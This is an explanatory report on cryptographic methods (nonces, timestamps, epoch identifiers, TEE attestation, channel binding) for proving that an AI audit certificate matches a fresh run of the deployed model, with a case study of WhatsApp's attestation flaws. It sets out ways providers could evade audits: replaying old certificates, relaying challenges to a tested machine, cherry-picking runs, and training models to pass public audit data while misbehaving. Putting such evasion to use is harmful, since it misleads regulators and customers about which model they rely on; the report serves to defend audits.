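# Cryptographic methods for verifying that an audit certificate belongs to a specific model run

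## What an audit certificate proves and how an old one can be reused

An audit certificate is a signed statement or mathematical proof that ties an AI model to a test and to the model's result on that test. The model's owner or operator (the provider) presents the certificate to whoever will check it (the verifier), who may be an auditor, a regulator, a business customer or an ordinary user. Cryptography makes a certificate very hard to forge, but a provider can still present a genuine certificate again where the verifier needs a new one, a problem security engineers call replay.

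Audits of AI companies are also becoming a legal requirement. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers (companies with high revenue that train the biggest models) to hire an independent third party for an annual audit of their compliance. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

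### One certificate, two models

Suppose that in March an auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests to version 1 of a provider's chatbot, which refuses 960 of them. The auditor signs a short file recording the result. In June the provider replaces version 1 with version 2, which nobody has tested. When a customer asks for evidence that the chatbot is safe, the provider sends the March file. The signature is still valid because the file hasn't changed since March.

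Written out, the file is

$$\text{Sign}(H(M_1),\ H(C),\ H(D),\ R)$$

where $M_1$ is version 1 of the model, $C$ the test code, $D$ the test data and $R$ the result, here 96%. $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same one, so a hash works as a fingerprint. $\text{Sign}$ is a digital signature. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these contents. A copy of a signed file is as valid as the original.

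The hash of the model fixes the exact weights, the numbers that training produced. The hash of the test code fixes how the test presents each request and scores each answer, so a provider cannot loosen the scoring rule afterwards undetected. The hash of the data fixes the 1,000 requests. The signature over all four fields stops anyone from moving the 96% result to another model or test.

A hash covers only what went into it. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a way to check which model a coding service runs, notes that besides the weights, a provider controls the sampling configuration, the reasoning mode, hidden system prompts and the numerical format. Any of these can change a model's behaviour while $H(M_1)$ stays the same. A careful auditor includes them in the hashed test code or adds a field for them to the certificate.

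None of the four fields specifies a date, how many times the provider ran the test, who asked for it, whether the test is still in force, or which model is answering customers in June.

The last gap exists because the customer cannot hash the model in service. $H(M_1)$ and $H(M_2)$ differ, so a hash would reveal the switch, but the weights are on the provider's servers and the customer sees only answers. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, ask whether the predictions a customer receives are "actually coming from the original audited model". Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list verifying that the deployed version matches the audited one among the field's unsolved problems.

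The customer could not reliably tell the versions apart by their answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that differences between models of one family can be subtle, can depend on the task, and are easy for a provider to mask with prompts or by editing the output. According to *CertClaim*, existing statistical checks either accuse honest providers who made an authorized change or miss close derivatives of the claimed model. Signing the traffic doesn't establish which version ran either. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed records of language-model API calls, warns against treating its records as evidence of exact model identity.

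*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that publishes a signed statement similar to the four-field certificate. The statement binds the hashes of a model, audit code and audit data to one aggregate result. The paper notes that its printed protocols leave out replay prevention, which a real deployment would need.

### Five kinds of reuse

Replay in the strict sense means showing the same file twice. Providers have other ways to pass off an old or selected result as a new one, and this report covers those too:

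- The provider changes the model after the test and goes on showing the certificate of the earlier version.
- A second verifier asks for a test, and the provider hands over the certificate from the first verifier's test. The second verifier takes it for a run made at its own request.
- The body that maintains the test withdraws it, for instance because the questions have leaked, and the provider still shows a certificate based on it.
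- The provider obtains a new signature on an old result. The signature, and any date next to it, is then recent although the run is not.
- The provider runs the test several times and shows only the best result, so that every file it presents is genuine and the selection stays out of sight.

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they decide that a model has changed enough to need renewed review. So the law leaves room for edits that do not void an earlier review. But a trivial patch and a complete retraining both change a model's hash, and a verifier who sees only that two hashes differ can't tell which happened.

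The withdrawn test is a serious problem. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider that knows the audit data before it fixes its model can construct training data so that a model trained on it in the ordinary way passes the audit but misbehaves elsewhere. In one attack, the provider could certify accuracy above 99% on the audit data while the model scored below 30% on new samples from the same distribution. The attacks did not break the cryptography, and the deployed model was the one certified. The researchers conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data, or if it reuses test data after the provider has learned a substantial part of it.

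The order of events therefore matters. The score may still be meaningful if the provider fixed the model before the questions leaked, but it may be meaningless if the provider trained the model afterward. A verifier cannot tell which happened from a certificate without dates.

### Result claims and run claims

Whether an old certificate is a problem depends on what the verifier wants to learn from it.

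A result claim has the form "this model scores $R$ on this test". If the model and the test are deterministic, the claim stays true indefinitely. With random sampling, repeated runs give different scores. Schnabl and colleagues ran one compressed model on 500 prompts per benchmark in three hardware set-ups and measured accuracies of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attributed the small differences to sampling. A rerun won't make a result claim false if the claim is worded "this model scored $R$ in one run" or gives an average over a stated number of runs.

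A run claim has the form "this run took place now, for you". An annual audit needs one, and so does a regulator who orders a new test after an incident. A run claim can't be reused because it would be false on the new occasion.

Reusing result claims is often desirable. In the same prototype, the model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second inside its protected environment, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, which makes it impractical to repeat a whole benchmark there for every customer. *RFC 9334*, the internet engineering community's reference architecture for remote attestation, describes caching and reusing evidence as beneficial when the evidence takes a lot of computation to produce. Reuel and colleagues sketch an arrangement that relies on reuse. The auditor has a certificate of the evaluated system placed in a public registry, and the user asks for a matching certificate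 with every answer. If the provider changes the system, the certificates no longer match. Reuel and colleagues caution that providers may change their systems more often than anyone audits them.

For run claims the verifier needs freshness, and there are two kinds of it. Let $t_0$ be the moment at which the verifier asks. A run has a start and an end, and the signature on its result comes last:

$$t_{\text{start}} \le t_{\text{end}} \le t_{\text{sign}}$$

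Signature freshness is evidence that someone signed the statement after the verifier asked ($t_{\text{sign}} > t_0$). Run freshness is evidence that the computation itself started after the verifier asked ($t_{\text{start}} > t_0$). Run freshness implies signature freshness, but the reverse does not hold, because the signer may have put a new signature on a result from last year.

Even run freshness does not prevent two of the five kinds of reuse. A provider can make ten fresh runs and show only the best. It can also reload version 1, run the test in front of the verifier, and then return to version 2. *CertClaim* assumes an opponent who may serve a substitute model in some or all sessions and who adapts to the auditor. A verifier who cares about the model in use therefore needs a link between the certificate and the service, even when the run is recent.

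### The building blocks

A commitment is a published value that fixes a model or a data set without revealing it. Luck and colleagues write it as $\text{Commit}(m; \rho)$, where $m$ is the content and $\rho$ is a random number. They require it to be hiding, meaning the value leaks nothing about $m$, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to different content later. Without the random number, an outsider who could guess the content could compute the value for each guess and compare it with the published one. Their example is an insurance company that keeps its claims model secret. The company commits to the model during the audit, then sends each customer a decision along with a proof that the committed model produced it. Customers can therefore check that the company isn't using version 2 after an audit of version 1, and the company doesn't have to show anyone the weights.

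A nonce is an unpredictable value that the verifier sends, uses once, and expects back inside the signed statement. A certificate signed in March cannot contain a nonce that the verifier generated in June. The nonce shows when the statement was signed, but not when the run took place. The verifier has to keep track of the nonces it has sent and normally sets a time limit for the reply.

A timestamp is a date and time inside the signed statement. It avoids the extra round trip that a nonce requires, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the clock and the honesty of whoever sets it.

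A monotonic counter is a stored number that can go up but never down. If each run raises the counter by one and the certificate includes the value, a verifier who receives certificates 3 and 7 knows that runs 4, 5 and 6 happened and that the provider has not shown their certificates. The counter must survive a rollback, in which the operator restores a machine or program to an earlier saved state. Otherwise, the operator could restore the old count too.

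A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and memory the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. The isolation holds against the operating system and the software that manages virtual machines. A provider can therefore run a test on its own premises with less opportunity to interfere. But many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on an outside clock that the operator controls.

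A measurement is the hash of the code or data that a TEE has loaded. An attestation is a statement about that measurement, signed with a key that the hardware maker vouches for. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the recipient checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measurement equals a reference value the recipient trusts, and that the nonce is fresh. An attestation on its own therefore covers only what the TEE has loaded. It becomes an audit certificate when the loaded code runs a test and adds the result, along with hashes of the model and the data, to the signed statement.

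A transparency log is a public record that people can only add to. If someone later deletes or alters an entry, outsiders can detect it.

### Who holds the signing key

All these methods end with a signature, so their value depends on who can produce it. The cases in the following sections fall into three groups according to who can sign.

In the first arrangement, the auditor holds the signing key. Luck and colleagues mention a version of this in which the auditor signs the provider's commitment to its model. The provider cannot create certificates or re-sign an old result by itself, but it can copy an existing certificate and show it to anyone long after the model has changed. The verifier also has to trust the auditor, which raises what Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, in which someone has to oversee the auditor too.

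Under the second arrangement, a hardware key sits inside the provider's machine, and the scheme works only if the provider cannot extract it. The RFC Editor document accordingly says that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to extract or modify its attestation keys. Some manufacturers may generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, and anyone who obtains the key during that process can forge attestations. Users of the certificate must therefore trust the hardware vendor instead of the provider. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, that vendor is Amazon's cloud division. They suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe, but then one broken TEE is enough to leak the model or the test data. The provider still controls the machine's power, network and disk, so it decides when the TEE starts,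 which inputs reach it and which outputs are released.

In the third and cheapest arrangement, the provider holds the key itself and signs its own results. The signature shows that the provider made the statement and prevents it from later denying this, which is useful in a dispute. It is weak evidence about the run, because the provider can sign any result with any nonce it receives.

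## Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers in internet attestation standards

A nonce is stronger evidence when the signing key is in hardware that the provider cannot open, as is usual in remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes three ways to establish freshness in that setting: signed timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications, issued it as an informational document, so it explains the options and leaves the message formats to other documents.

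The architecture has three main roles. The attester is the machine that makes signed statements about itself, called evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with trusted values and issues an attestation result. The relying party reads that result and decides whether to act on it. In an AI audit, the attester would be the provider's TEE, the verifier could be a checking service that the auditor runs, and the relying party could be a customer. One organisation can hold two of these roles.

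Results can reach a relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier, keeps it, and shows it to relying parties later. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. An audit certificate usually follows the passport model, so the provider decides when to show it and to whom.

With any of these methods, the checking party estimates how old a statement is and compares that age with a threshold $T$ it chooses. A machine can change right after it signs a statement, so passing the check means only that the statement is recent enough for that party's purposes.

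### Signed timestamps

The attester signs its claims together with the time, $t_{\text{sign}}$. The verifier reads them at $t_{\text{check}}$ and accepts if

$$t_{\text{check}} - t_{\text{sign}} < T$$

where $T$ has to be large enough to absorb any difference between the two clocks. The verifier then signs a result that contains $t_{\text{check}}$ and possibly an expiry time $t_{\text{exp}}$. The attester stores the result and shows it to the relying party, which checks at the moment of use that $t_{\text{use}} - t_{\text{check}}$ is below its own threshold, or that $t_{\text{use}} < t_{\text{exp}}$. A relying party that goes on using a result, for instance throughout a long connection, has to keep checking.

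With timestamps, nobody needs to keep a record of individual requests. But a provider that controls the clock can set it forward to June while it is still March, collect evidence dated June, and present that evidence in June. Birkholz and colleagues therefore want trust in the clock to rest on an endorsement (a statement from someone who vouches for the device) and normally also on claims about how the clock synchronises.

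A timestamp also doesn't tie evidence to a particular verifier, so two verifiers who ask on the same day can receive the same evidence, and both will accept it.

### Nonces

With nonces, only the checking party needs a clock:

1. The verifier generates an unpredictable nonce, notes the time $t_0$, and sends the nonce to the attester.
2. The attester signs its claims together with the nonce and returns the evidence.
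3. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and checks that

$$t_{\text{check}} - t_0 < T$$

Both times come from the verifier's clock, so the provider can't change them by altering its own. The verifier has to keep every unanswered nonce in memory. If it doesn't also keep a record of the nonces it has already accepted, the provider can get the same evidence accepted twice.

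The proof also works only for the party that generated the nonce. Someone who reads the evidence a month later sees a random string and cannot tell who generated it or when.

A customer who receives a passport therefore needs a nonce of its own. It sends this second nonce at $t_0'$. The provider's TEE signs the second nonce, the stored result and the time $d$ that has passed since the TEE produced the original evidence. The customer accepts if

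$$(t_{\text{use}} - t_0') + d < T$$

The customer has to trust the TEE to report $d$ correctly, and the only basis for that trust is the verifier's result. The verifier can also write a lifetime $L$ into the result, and the customer then checks that $t_{\text{use}} - t_0' < L$. This check only limits how long the customer keeps using the result, because it counts from the customer's own nonce. A year-old result with a lifetime of one day would pass it, and only $d$ would show how old the result was.

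The background-check model avoids this difficulty because nobody has to judge a stored result. The customer gets a nonce from the verifier, relays it to the attester, and passes the evidence back to the verifier for a verdict. However, the auditor's service must be online whenever a customer wants to check.

### How long a nonce has to be

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, defines a common format for attestation claims. Unlike RFC 9334, it is on the IETF's standards track. A nonce must have at least 64 bits of entropy, so a guess succeeds at best once in $2^{64}$ tries. In the binary format a nonce is 8 to 64 bytes long, so an 8-byte nonce must be entirely random. In the text format the range is 8 to 88 bytes, because text encoding makes values longer. A token can contain several nonces for checks that happen in stages.

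Suppose a verifier issues $n$ random nonces out of $N$ possible values. The chance that any two are equal is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{n^2}{2N}$$

Among a million random 64-bit nonces, the chance that any two match is about $10^{12} / (2 \times 1.84 \times 10^{19})$, or 2.7 in 100 million. A repeat matters because the provider could answer the second challenge with the evidence it signed for the first. Using 128 random bits makes each nonce eight bytes longer and reduces the chance to about $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$.

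A nonce has to be unpredictable as well as unique, because the provider could have its TEE sign any number of guessed nonces in advance and store the answers. If the verifier picks 64-bit nonces at random, a million stored answers give the provider about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of matching the next challenge. If the verifier instead numbered its challenges 1, 2, 3 and so on, none would repeat, but the provider could prepare the answer to Friday's challenge on Monday.

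### Epoch identifiers

Nonces become a burden when one verifier deals with thousands of machines. Birkholz and colleagues' third method replaces individual challenges with a broadcast. A distributor, the only party that needs a clock, sends a new identifier to attesters, verifiers and relying parties at intervals, say every ten minutes. The attester includes the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier accepts the evidence if the identifier is among the last few it has received.

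In the passport model, the verifier's result contains the identifier $I$ that the verifier used when evaluating the evidence. If a new identifier $I'$ has been issued by the time the attester shows the result to a customer, the attester sends $I'$ too. The customer accepts the result if it has received $I'$ and still has $I$ stored.

The number of identifiers the verifier must remember grows in proportion to $\delta / E$, where $\delta$ is how many minutes after the fastest participant the slowest one receives each identifier, and $E$ is the number of minutes between new identifiers. A delay of 30 minutes with ten-minute epochs means a window of roughly three epochs. The verifier stores only this short list, however many machines report to it. The tradeoff is that with $k$ identifiers in the window, evidence can be about $kE$ minutes old and still pass.

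An attacker who can alter the identifiers could hold everyone in one epoch forever. Signing the identifiers prevents this, but withholding them is harder to prevent. A machine that gets no new identifiers stays in a past epoch, and others normally reject its evidence as stale. Delay is worse, because a verifier that receives identifiers late can accept evidence from a past epoch as fresh even if someone has since compromised the machine that produced it. Sequence checks reveal dropped or reordered identifiers, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that these checks do not stop delay.

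If the provider delays the epoch identifiers going to its own TEE, it only makes its own evidence look older. But delaying those going to the verifier can make old evidence look fresh, so a verifier should receive them over a connection that the provider doesn't control.

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from July, defines concrete formats for the idea. It calls the distributor the Epoch Bell. A marker can contain a date, a random value that many parties share, or a counter that only increases. Anyone who holds the Bell's signing key can issue markers that look fresh, so in an audit the provider must not run the Bell.

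The draft also addresses the length of the window. Honest machines on slow connections fail the check if the window is too short, but a long window lets a machine produce evidence while in a good state and release it after the state has changed. A model provider could attest version 1, switch to version 2, and send the evidence before the window closes.

When each session needs its own proof, Birkholz and colleagues recommend putting a nonce next to the marker in the evidence. The verifier then checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the marker's signature leads back to the Bell, and that the marker falls within the window. The nonce lets that verifier confirm that the evidence is fresh. A dated marker can also show a later reader who trusts the Bell that the attester signed after a certain time.

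One marker type, the epoclet, is meant for verifiers that run on many servers. It is 44 to 64 bytes long and contains the time and a keyed hash that any server with the shared key can recompute. One server can therefore issue the challenge and another can check the answer without sharing a list of open nonces. But if no server records accepted answers, the same evidence can pass more than once before the epoclet expires.

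### A fresh signature on an old run

Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers all show how recently the claims were signed. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in RFC 9334 that the values in those claims may be much older than the nonce. For example, a device may measure its software at start-up, store the measurements, and sign them once it has a network connection and a nonce.

A benchmark score can wait in storage in the same way. Suppose the test takes six hours and the verifier allows five minutes for a reply:

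| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The provider's TEE starts the benchmark on version 1 of the model. |
| Monday, 15:00 | The run ends with a score of 96%, and the program saves the score. |
| Friday, 10:00:00 | The verifier sends a nonce. |
| Friday, 10:00:02 | The program loads the saved score and signs it together with the nonce. |
| Friday, 10:00:03 | The verifier receives the evidence. The signature is valid, the nonce matches, and three seconds have passed. |

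The evidence passes every check. In the notation of the previous section,

$$t_{\text{start}} < t_{\text{end}} < t_0 < t_{\text{sign}}$$

so the signature is fresh and the run is not. The benchmark's questions could have leaked on Tuesday, or the provider could have put version 2 into service on Wednesday, and the evidence would look the same.

Birkholz and colleagues make it the signer's responsibility to ensure that old values are still fresh when it signs them. They also offer a check. The attester reports how old the value was when it signed, and the verifier adds that age to the time it measured itself:

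$$(t_{\text{check}} - t_0) + (t_{\text{sign}} - t_{\text{end}}) < T$$

In the example, the second term is 91 hours, so the evidence fails. The attester doesn't need the correct date, only a clock that keeps running. But the verifier has to trust the program that reports the age, and if the program doesn't report it, the verifier has only the first term.

A stricter deadline doesn't help. A six-hour benchmark can't start and finish within five minutes, so an answer after three seconds proves that the run began before the nonce arrived. A verifier that wants a new run has to allow more than six hours, but then a saved score from Monday also passes. To show that a run is fresh, the program should report the time since the run started. The age of the value is not quite the right measure because it counts from the end of the run, so a benchmark that was almost finished when the nonce arrived would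 look new.

Supplying the nonce before the run is safer. The TEE's program can accept a nonce, run the benchmark from the start, and sign the score together with that nonce and no other. The verifier must then confirm that the measurement in the attestation belongs to a program that works this way, which requires someone to have read the code. The program could also use the nonce to choose the questions or seed the model's random sampling, so that a score from an earlier run would not fit the new challenge.

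### Where the nonce sits in hardware evidence

Current hardware has a place for the challenge, though the manufacturers use different names:

- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer has started, issues a signed statement called a quote. The challenge goes into its extraData field.
- Amazon's Nitro enclaves, the TEEs in its cloud, issue an attestation document with a field called nonce and a separate field for the user's own data.
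- Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, each have a 64-byte field for report data that software inside the virtual machine fills in.
- Nvidia's GPUs receive a nonce with the request for measurements and return it in the signed report.

Designers can still leave the nonce out, as WhatsApp's did on its private AI servers.

On Intel and AMD hardware the 64 bytes have to serve two purposes, because the audit result needs a place under the signature too. A hash solves the problem. For a nonce $r$ and the four fields of the audit certificate, the program can write

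$$\text{ReportData} = H(r,\ H(M_1),\ H(C),\ H(D),\ R)$$

A 512-bit hash exactly fills the 64-byte field. The provider sends the individual values along with the report, and the verifier recomputes the hash using the nonce it stored. However, the processor signs any 64 bytes the software supplies, so although the hash ties the result to the nonce, only the measured program can ensure that the result came from a run.

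Large models run on GPUs while the program that controls the test runs on a CPU, so the verifier receives at least two reports. If only the CPU report contains the nonce, the provider can pair it with a GPU report made before it changed the GPU's firmware or switched off a protection. When both reports contain the same nonce, the verifier knows that both signatures are recent, but not that the two chips are in the same machine, since the provider could forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere. To rule that out, the verifier needs evidence of a protected connection between the CPU and the GPU.

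### Nonces in certificate requests

*Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single nonce can cover several components. It is an unfinished IETF draft, with a new version dated October 2026. One component, the lead attester, receives the nonce, passes it to the others and collects their evidence. Some components accept only certain nonce lengths. Arm's attestation token, for example, takes nonces of 32, 48 or 64 bytes. In the July version, a component may convert the nonce if the conversion follows a fixed rule, keeps enough entropy, and lets the verifier reproduce the result.

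The certificates in the draft's title are not audit certificates. They are the ordinary digital certificates in which a certification authority confirms that a public key belongs to a certain device or organisation. A device that asks for one can include attestation evidence, for example to show that its private key sits in protected hardware. The draft adds a step before the request:

1. The device asks the authority for a nonce and may specify a length between 8 and 64 bytes.
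2. The authority generates the nonce, or gets one from a verifier, and returns it, optionally with a validity period in seconds. The examples use 600.
3. The device generates its key pair, produces evidence that contains the nonce, and sends both the evidence and the certificate request.
4. The authority has a verifier check the evidence and then issues the certificate.

The authority doesn't parse the evidence, so it can't see which nonce is inside and has to link the nonce to the later request through a shared session or transaction number. An authority that doesn't require freshness returns an empty nonce.

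Open nonces take up memory, and an attacker can exhaust it by requesting many nonces and answering none. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, a cap on the number of open nonces, and limits on how fast anyone can request them. Their draft also keeps the restriction from RFC 9334 that a nonce establishes freshness for the evidence as a whole, not separately for the other claims inside it.

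In an audit, such a certificate could confirm that the key in a provider's TEE is genuine. But the authority checks the nonce only once, when it issues the certificate, which may stay valid for months. Signatures that the TEE makes with the key during that time need their own nonces.

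## WhatsApp's private AI servers and the missing nonce

Meta built a large attestation system, Private Processing, without a nonce, and outside reviewers caught the omission before launch. The system lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest wording. Phones can't run the larger models, so the messages have to go to Meta's servers, but WhatsApp promises users that Meta cannot read them. Meta therefore runs the models inside TEEs, and each phone checks an attestation before it sends any messages. Like an audit's verifier, the phone has to establish what is running on a machine that someone else controls.

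### How the phone checks the server

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025; third version October 2026) describes the design. To open a session, the phone sends its request through a relay that hides the user's internet address from Meta. A load balancer at Meta then picks a server without access to the user's identity. The server is a virtual machine that an AMD processor protects with SEV-SNP.

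The phone and server connect using TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Private Processing uses attestation where a website would show a certificate from a certification authority. The server creates a key pair inside the TEE, and the processor signs a report containing the measurement of the loaded software and a hash of the public key $pk$. Only a server with the matching private key $sk$ can complete the handshake, the exchange that opens a TLS connection, so the phone can conclude that its connection ends inside a TEE running the measured software. To decide whether that software is acceptable, the phone checks for a signature from Cloudflare, an outside company that keeps a log of the versions Meta has registered.

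The phone checks only one machine this way, the orchestrator, which coordinates the request. The orchestrator's software checks the machines that run the models, and each of those checks its own GPU when it starts.

### One break-in, lasting impersonation

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe the review in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*. Six consultants worked on it for a total of 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, with full access to the source code. They assumed that the attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the servers. Of their 28 findings, they rated 8 as high severity, 4 as medium, 4 as low and 12 as informational. By August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved 4. The other 8 were of low or informational severity.

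Finding 7, one of the high-severity ones, was that remote attestation lacked freshness. The field for the server's own data contained only

$$\text{ReportData} = H(pk)$$

The report contained nothing from the phone, so the server could show the same one to every phone. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a separate review by the security firm NCC Group, adds that the server created its key pair at start-up and could keep using it for a long time if nobody restarted the machine.

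Suppose an attacker breaks into one TEE and copies $sk$ and the old report. The attacker can then use an ordinary computer with no protected hardware to answer requests from phones. The computer passes each phone's checks because it presents a valid AMD signature and the right measurement, and it holds the matching private key. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a blog post from April 2026, the missing nonce meant that a single successful break-in would give an attacker a permanent backdoor.

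Hess and colleagues rated the attack as difficult because the attacker must first break into a TEE. Some break-ins require physical access and others require millions of measurements, but either is far easier to do once in a laboratory than repeatedly on machines in service.

An expiry date on the server's certificate would not have helped. The server signs that certificate itself and the attestation report covered only the public key, so anyone with $sk$ could have written a new certificate with later dates. TLS has its own replay protection, which Bakos Lang and colleagues describe, but it only stops people from resending recorded traffic. An attacker who holds $sk$ performs a new, correct handshake each time, and only the attestation inside it is old.

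### The repaired exchange

Meta's fix was to include a random value from the phone in every report. A TLS client already sends 32 random bytes, called client_random, in its first message, so the nonce doesn't cost an extra round trip. The exchange now runs as follows:

1. The phone sends its first TLS message, which contains the random value $r$.
2. The attestation agent, a program inside the TEE, generates a new key pair for this connection.
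3. The agent assembles a bundle $B$ with $r$, AMD's certificates for the processor, and Cloudflare's signatures on the loaded software.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, a hash of $pk$ and a hash of $B$.
5. The agent puts $pk$, the bundle and the report into a certificate and sends it to the phone.
6. The phone checks that $r$ is the value it sent and that the hash of $pk$ matches. It also checks that the signatures lead back to AMD's root key, that the processor's firmware is recent enough, and that Cloudflare's signatures are valid and current.
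7. The server proves in the handshake that it holds $sk$, and the phone sends the messages over the encrypted connection.

If a check fails, the phone closes the connection and sends no messages. Leaving the exact encoding aside, the signed field is now

$$\text{ReportData} = (H(pk),\ H(B)), \qquad B = (r,\ \text{certificates},\ \text{Cloudflare signatures})$$

A stolen report contains an old $r$, and the attacker cannot swap in a new one because the processor's signature covers $H(B)$. To keep impersonating the server, the attacker would need a new report for each connection, which requires either continued control of a TEE or the processor's signing key. Hess and colleagues checked the change and marked the finding as resolved.

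They also describe using dates to limit reuse. The server's certificate would last an hour, and a second certificate for the host machine would last a day and contain a timestamp signed by a third party. The report would cover both certificates, so nobody could change the dates later. An attacker could still use a stolen key for up to an hour, whereas a nonce makes the stolen report useless for the next connection.

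A fresh signature is enough here, although it wasn't for the benchmark saved on Monday and signed on Friday. The phone sends its messages after the handshake, and nobody can summarise them before receiving them, so the run must also be new.

The server could in principle change its software after signing the report. Meta prevents this by loading the application only once, at start-up. To load another version, an operator has to restart the virtual machine, which ends the session.

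### When a genuine machine answers for another

A nonce alone does not prevent a relay attack, in which a genuine machine answers a fresh challenge on behalf of a different one. Suppose a provider has two servers. Server A is a TEE running version 1 of a model, which an auditor has tested, and server B is an ordinary computer running version 2, which nobody has tested. A customer connects to B and sends a nonce. B forwards the nonce to A, A's processor signs it together with the measurement of version 1, and B passes the report back. Because the signature is genuine, the nonce is correct and the reply arrives promptly, the customer wrongly concludes that it is connected to version 1 and sends its questions to version 2.

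The remedy is channel binding, which puts a hash of the connection's public key in the signed report. B can show the customer A's report, but it can't complete the handshake because the private key never left A. If B offers its own key instead, the hash doesn't match. B can still forward all the encrypted traffic to A, but then A answers the questions and B only relays data. Ordinary WhatsApp requests pass through intermediaries in this way without harm.

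WhatsApp's original design had this binding but no nonce, so it resisted relay attacks, though an attacker could still reuse a stolen key. A design with a nonce but no key would be vulnerable to relay attacks instead.

Trail of Bits recommends going further and attesting to a value derived from the handshake transcript, the record of everything both sides sent while opening the connection. Meta's report contains only a random value from the phone, but a transcript also includes the server's contribution, so a report based on it matches exactly one connection.

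Channel binding identifies where a connection ends, but the program there may send the work elsewhere. Private Processing does this openly for web search. If the user allows it, the model inside the TEE writes a search query, which leaves the TEE unencrypted and goes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. A dishonest provider could write a program that forwards whole questions to an untested model, and its attestation would still be accurate, so someone has to read the measured code. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's virtual machine images from public source code and rated this a high-severity problem. Meta had only partly fixed it by August 2025.

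### Whose machine signed

Finding 10, also of high severity, was that the phone checked that an AMD processor had signed the report, but not which one. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some AMD processors, and Hess and colleagues note that such keys are freely available online, while AMD still issues seven-year certificates for the affected chips. Anyone with one of these keys can sign a report with any nonce, public key and measurement, so the nonce and public-key checks added for finding 7 don't stop a forged report.

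Bakos Lang and colleagues also note that attestation in general shows that the expected software is running on the expected kind of hardware, but not that the hardware belongs to Meta. They are partly reassured because the phone encrypts its TLS messages a second time with the public key of Meta's gateway, so a successful handshake means that Meta's infrastructure took part. This works against outsiders but does little against an attacker inside Meta, which is where Hess and colleagues place the impostor in their scenarios for findings 7 and 10. An AI provider that wants to mislead its auditor is also an insider, since it runs the gateway.

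Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta issue each approved server a certificate containing the processor's serial number. The phone would compare that number with the one in AMD's certificate for the signing key. Checking the attestation report instead would not be enough, because someone with a stolen key can write any serial number there. They could not change the number in AMD's certificate, which only AMD can sign. Hess and colleagues also advised against using an alternative AMD key that Meta could load onto its processors, because an attacker could extract it from a single compromised chip that never appears in any log.

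Meta chose a weaker remedy. It records each server's hardware identity when it first joins the system and watches for unexpected changes. It also publishes a hash of each processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Meta considers this sufficient for now and plans stronger proof of host identity in future designs. Hess and colleagues consider the finding only partly resolved, because outsiders can't tell from a log entry whether a chip is intact or where it came from. However, the log lets an investigator check later whether Meta registered a chip whose key is known to have leaked.

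### Fresh reports about old software

A fresh report from an approved machine can still describe software that should no longer be in use. Cloudflare's signatures on registered software had no time limit, so an attacker could have kept using an old version with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. Bakos Lang and colleagues, who made 21 findings in 115 person-days, list this among their three most notable. Hess and colleagues also noticed that the signatures never expired, but rated the problem as informational.

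Meta added expiry dates. The basic virtual machine image now expires after weeks, and models expire after months because Meta updates them less often. Meta also publishes a revocation list every three hours for versions it has to withdraw early, and each signature on the list lasts 24 hours.

To keep the host from setting the clock back, the virtual machine fetches an authenticated time when it starts, then counts forward with a timer that the host can't influence. The phone also sends its time, and the orchestrator uses the later of the two when it checks the other machines. If either clock is right, setting the other back won't make the orchestrator accept expired software.

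A verifier of audit certificates needs a list like Meta's for withdrawn tests.

### What an audit certificate has to cover

For a provider that wants to mislead a customer about the model in service, each missing element leaves a different opening:

| The signed statement covers | What the provider could still do |
|---|---|
| Software and session key | Reuse an old report, if it has the matching private key |
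| Software and nonce | Have a tested machine answer for an untested one |
| Software, nonce and session key | Sign with a key taken from a compromised chip anywhere |
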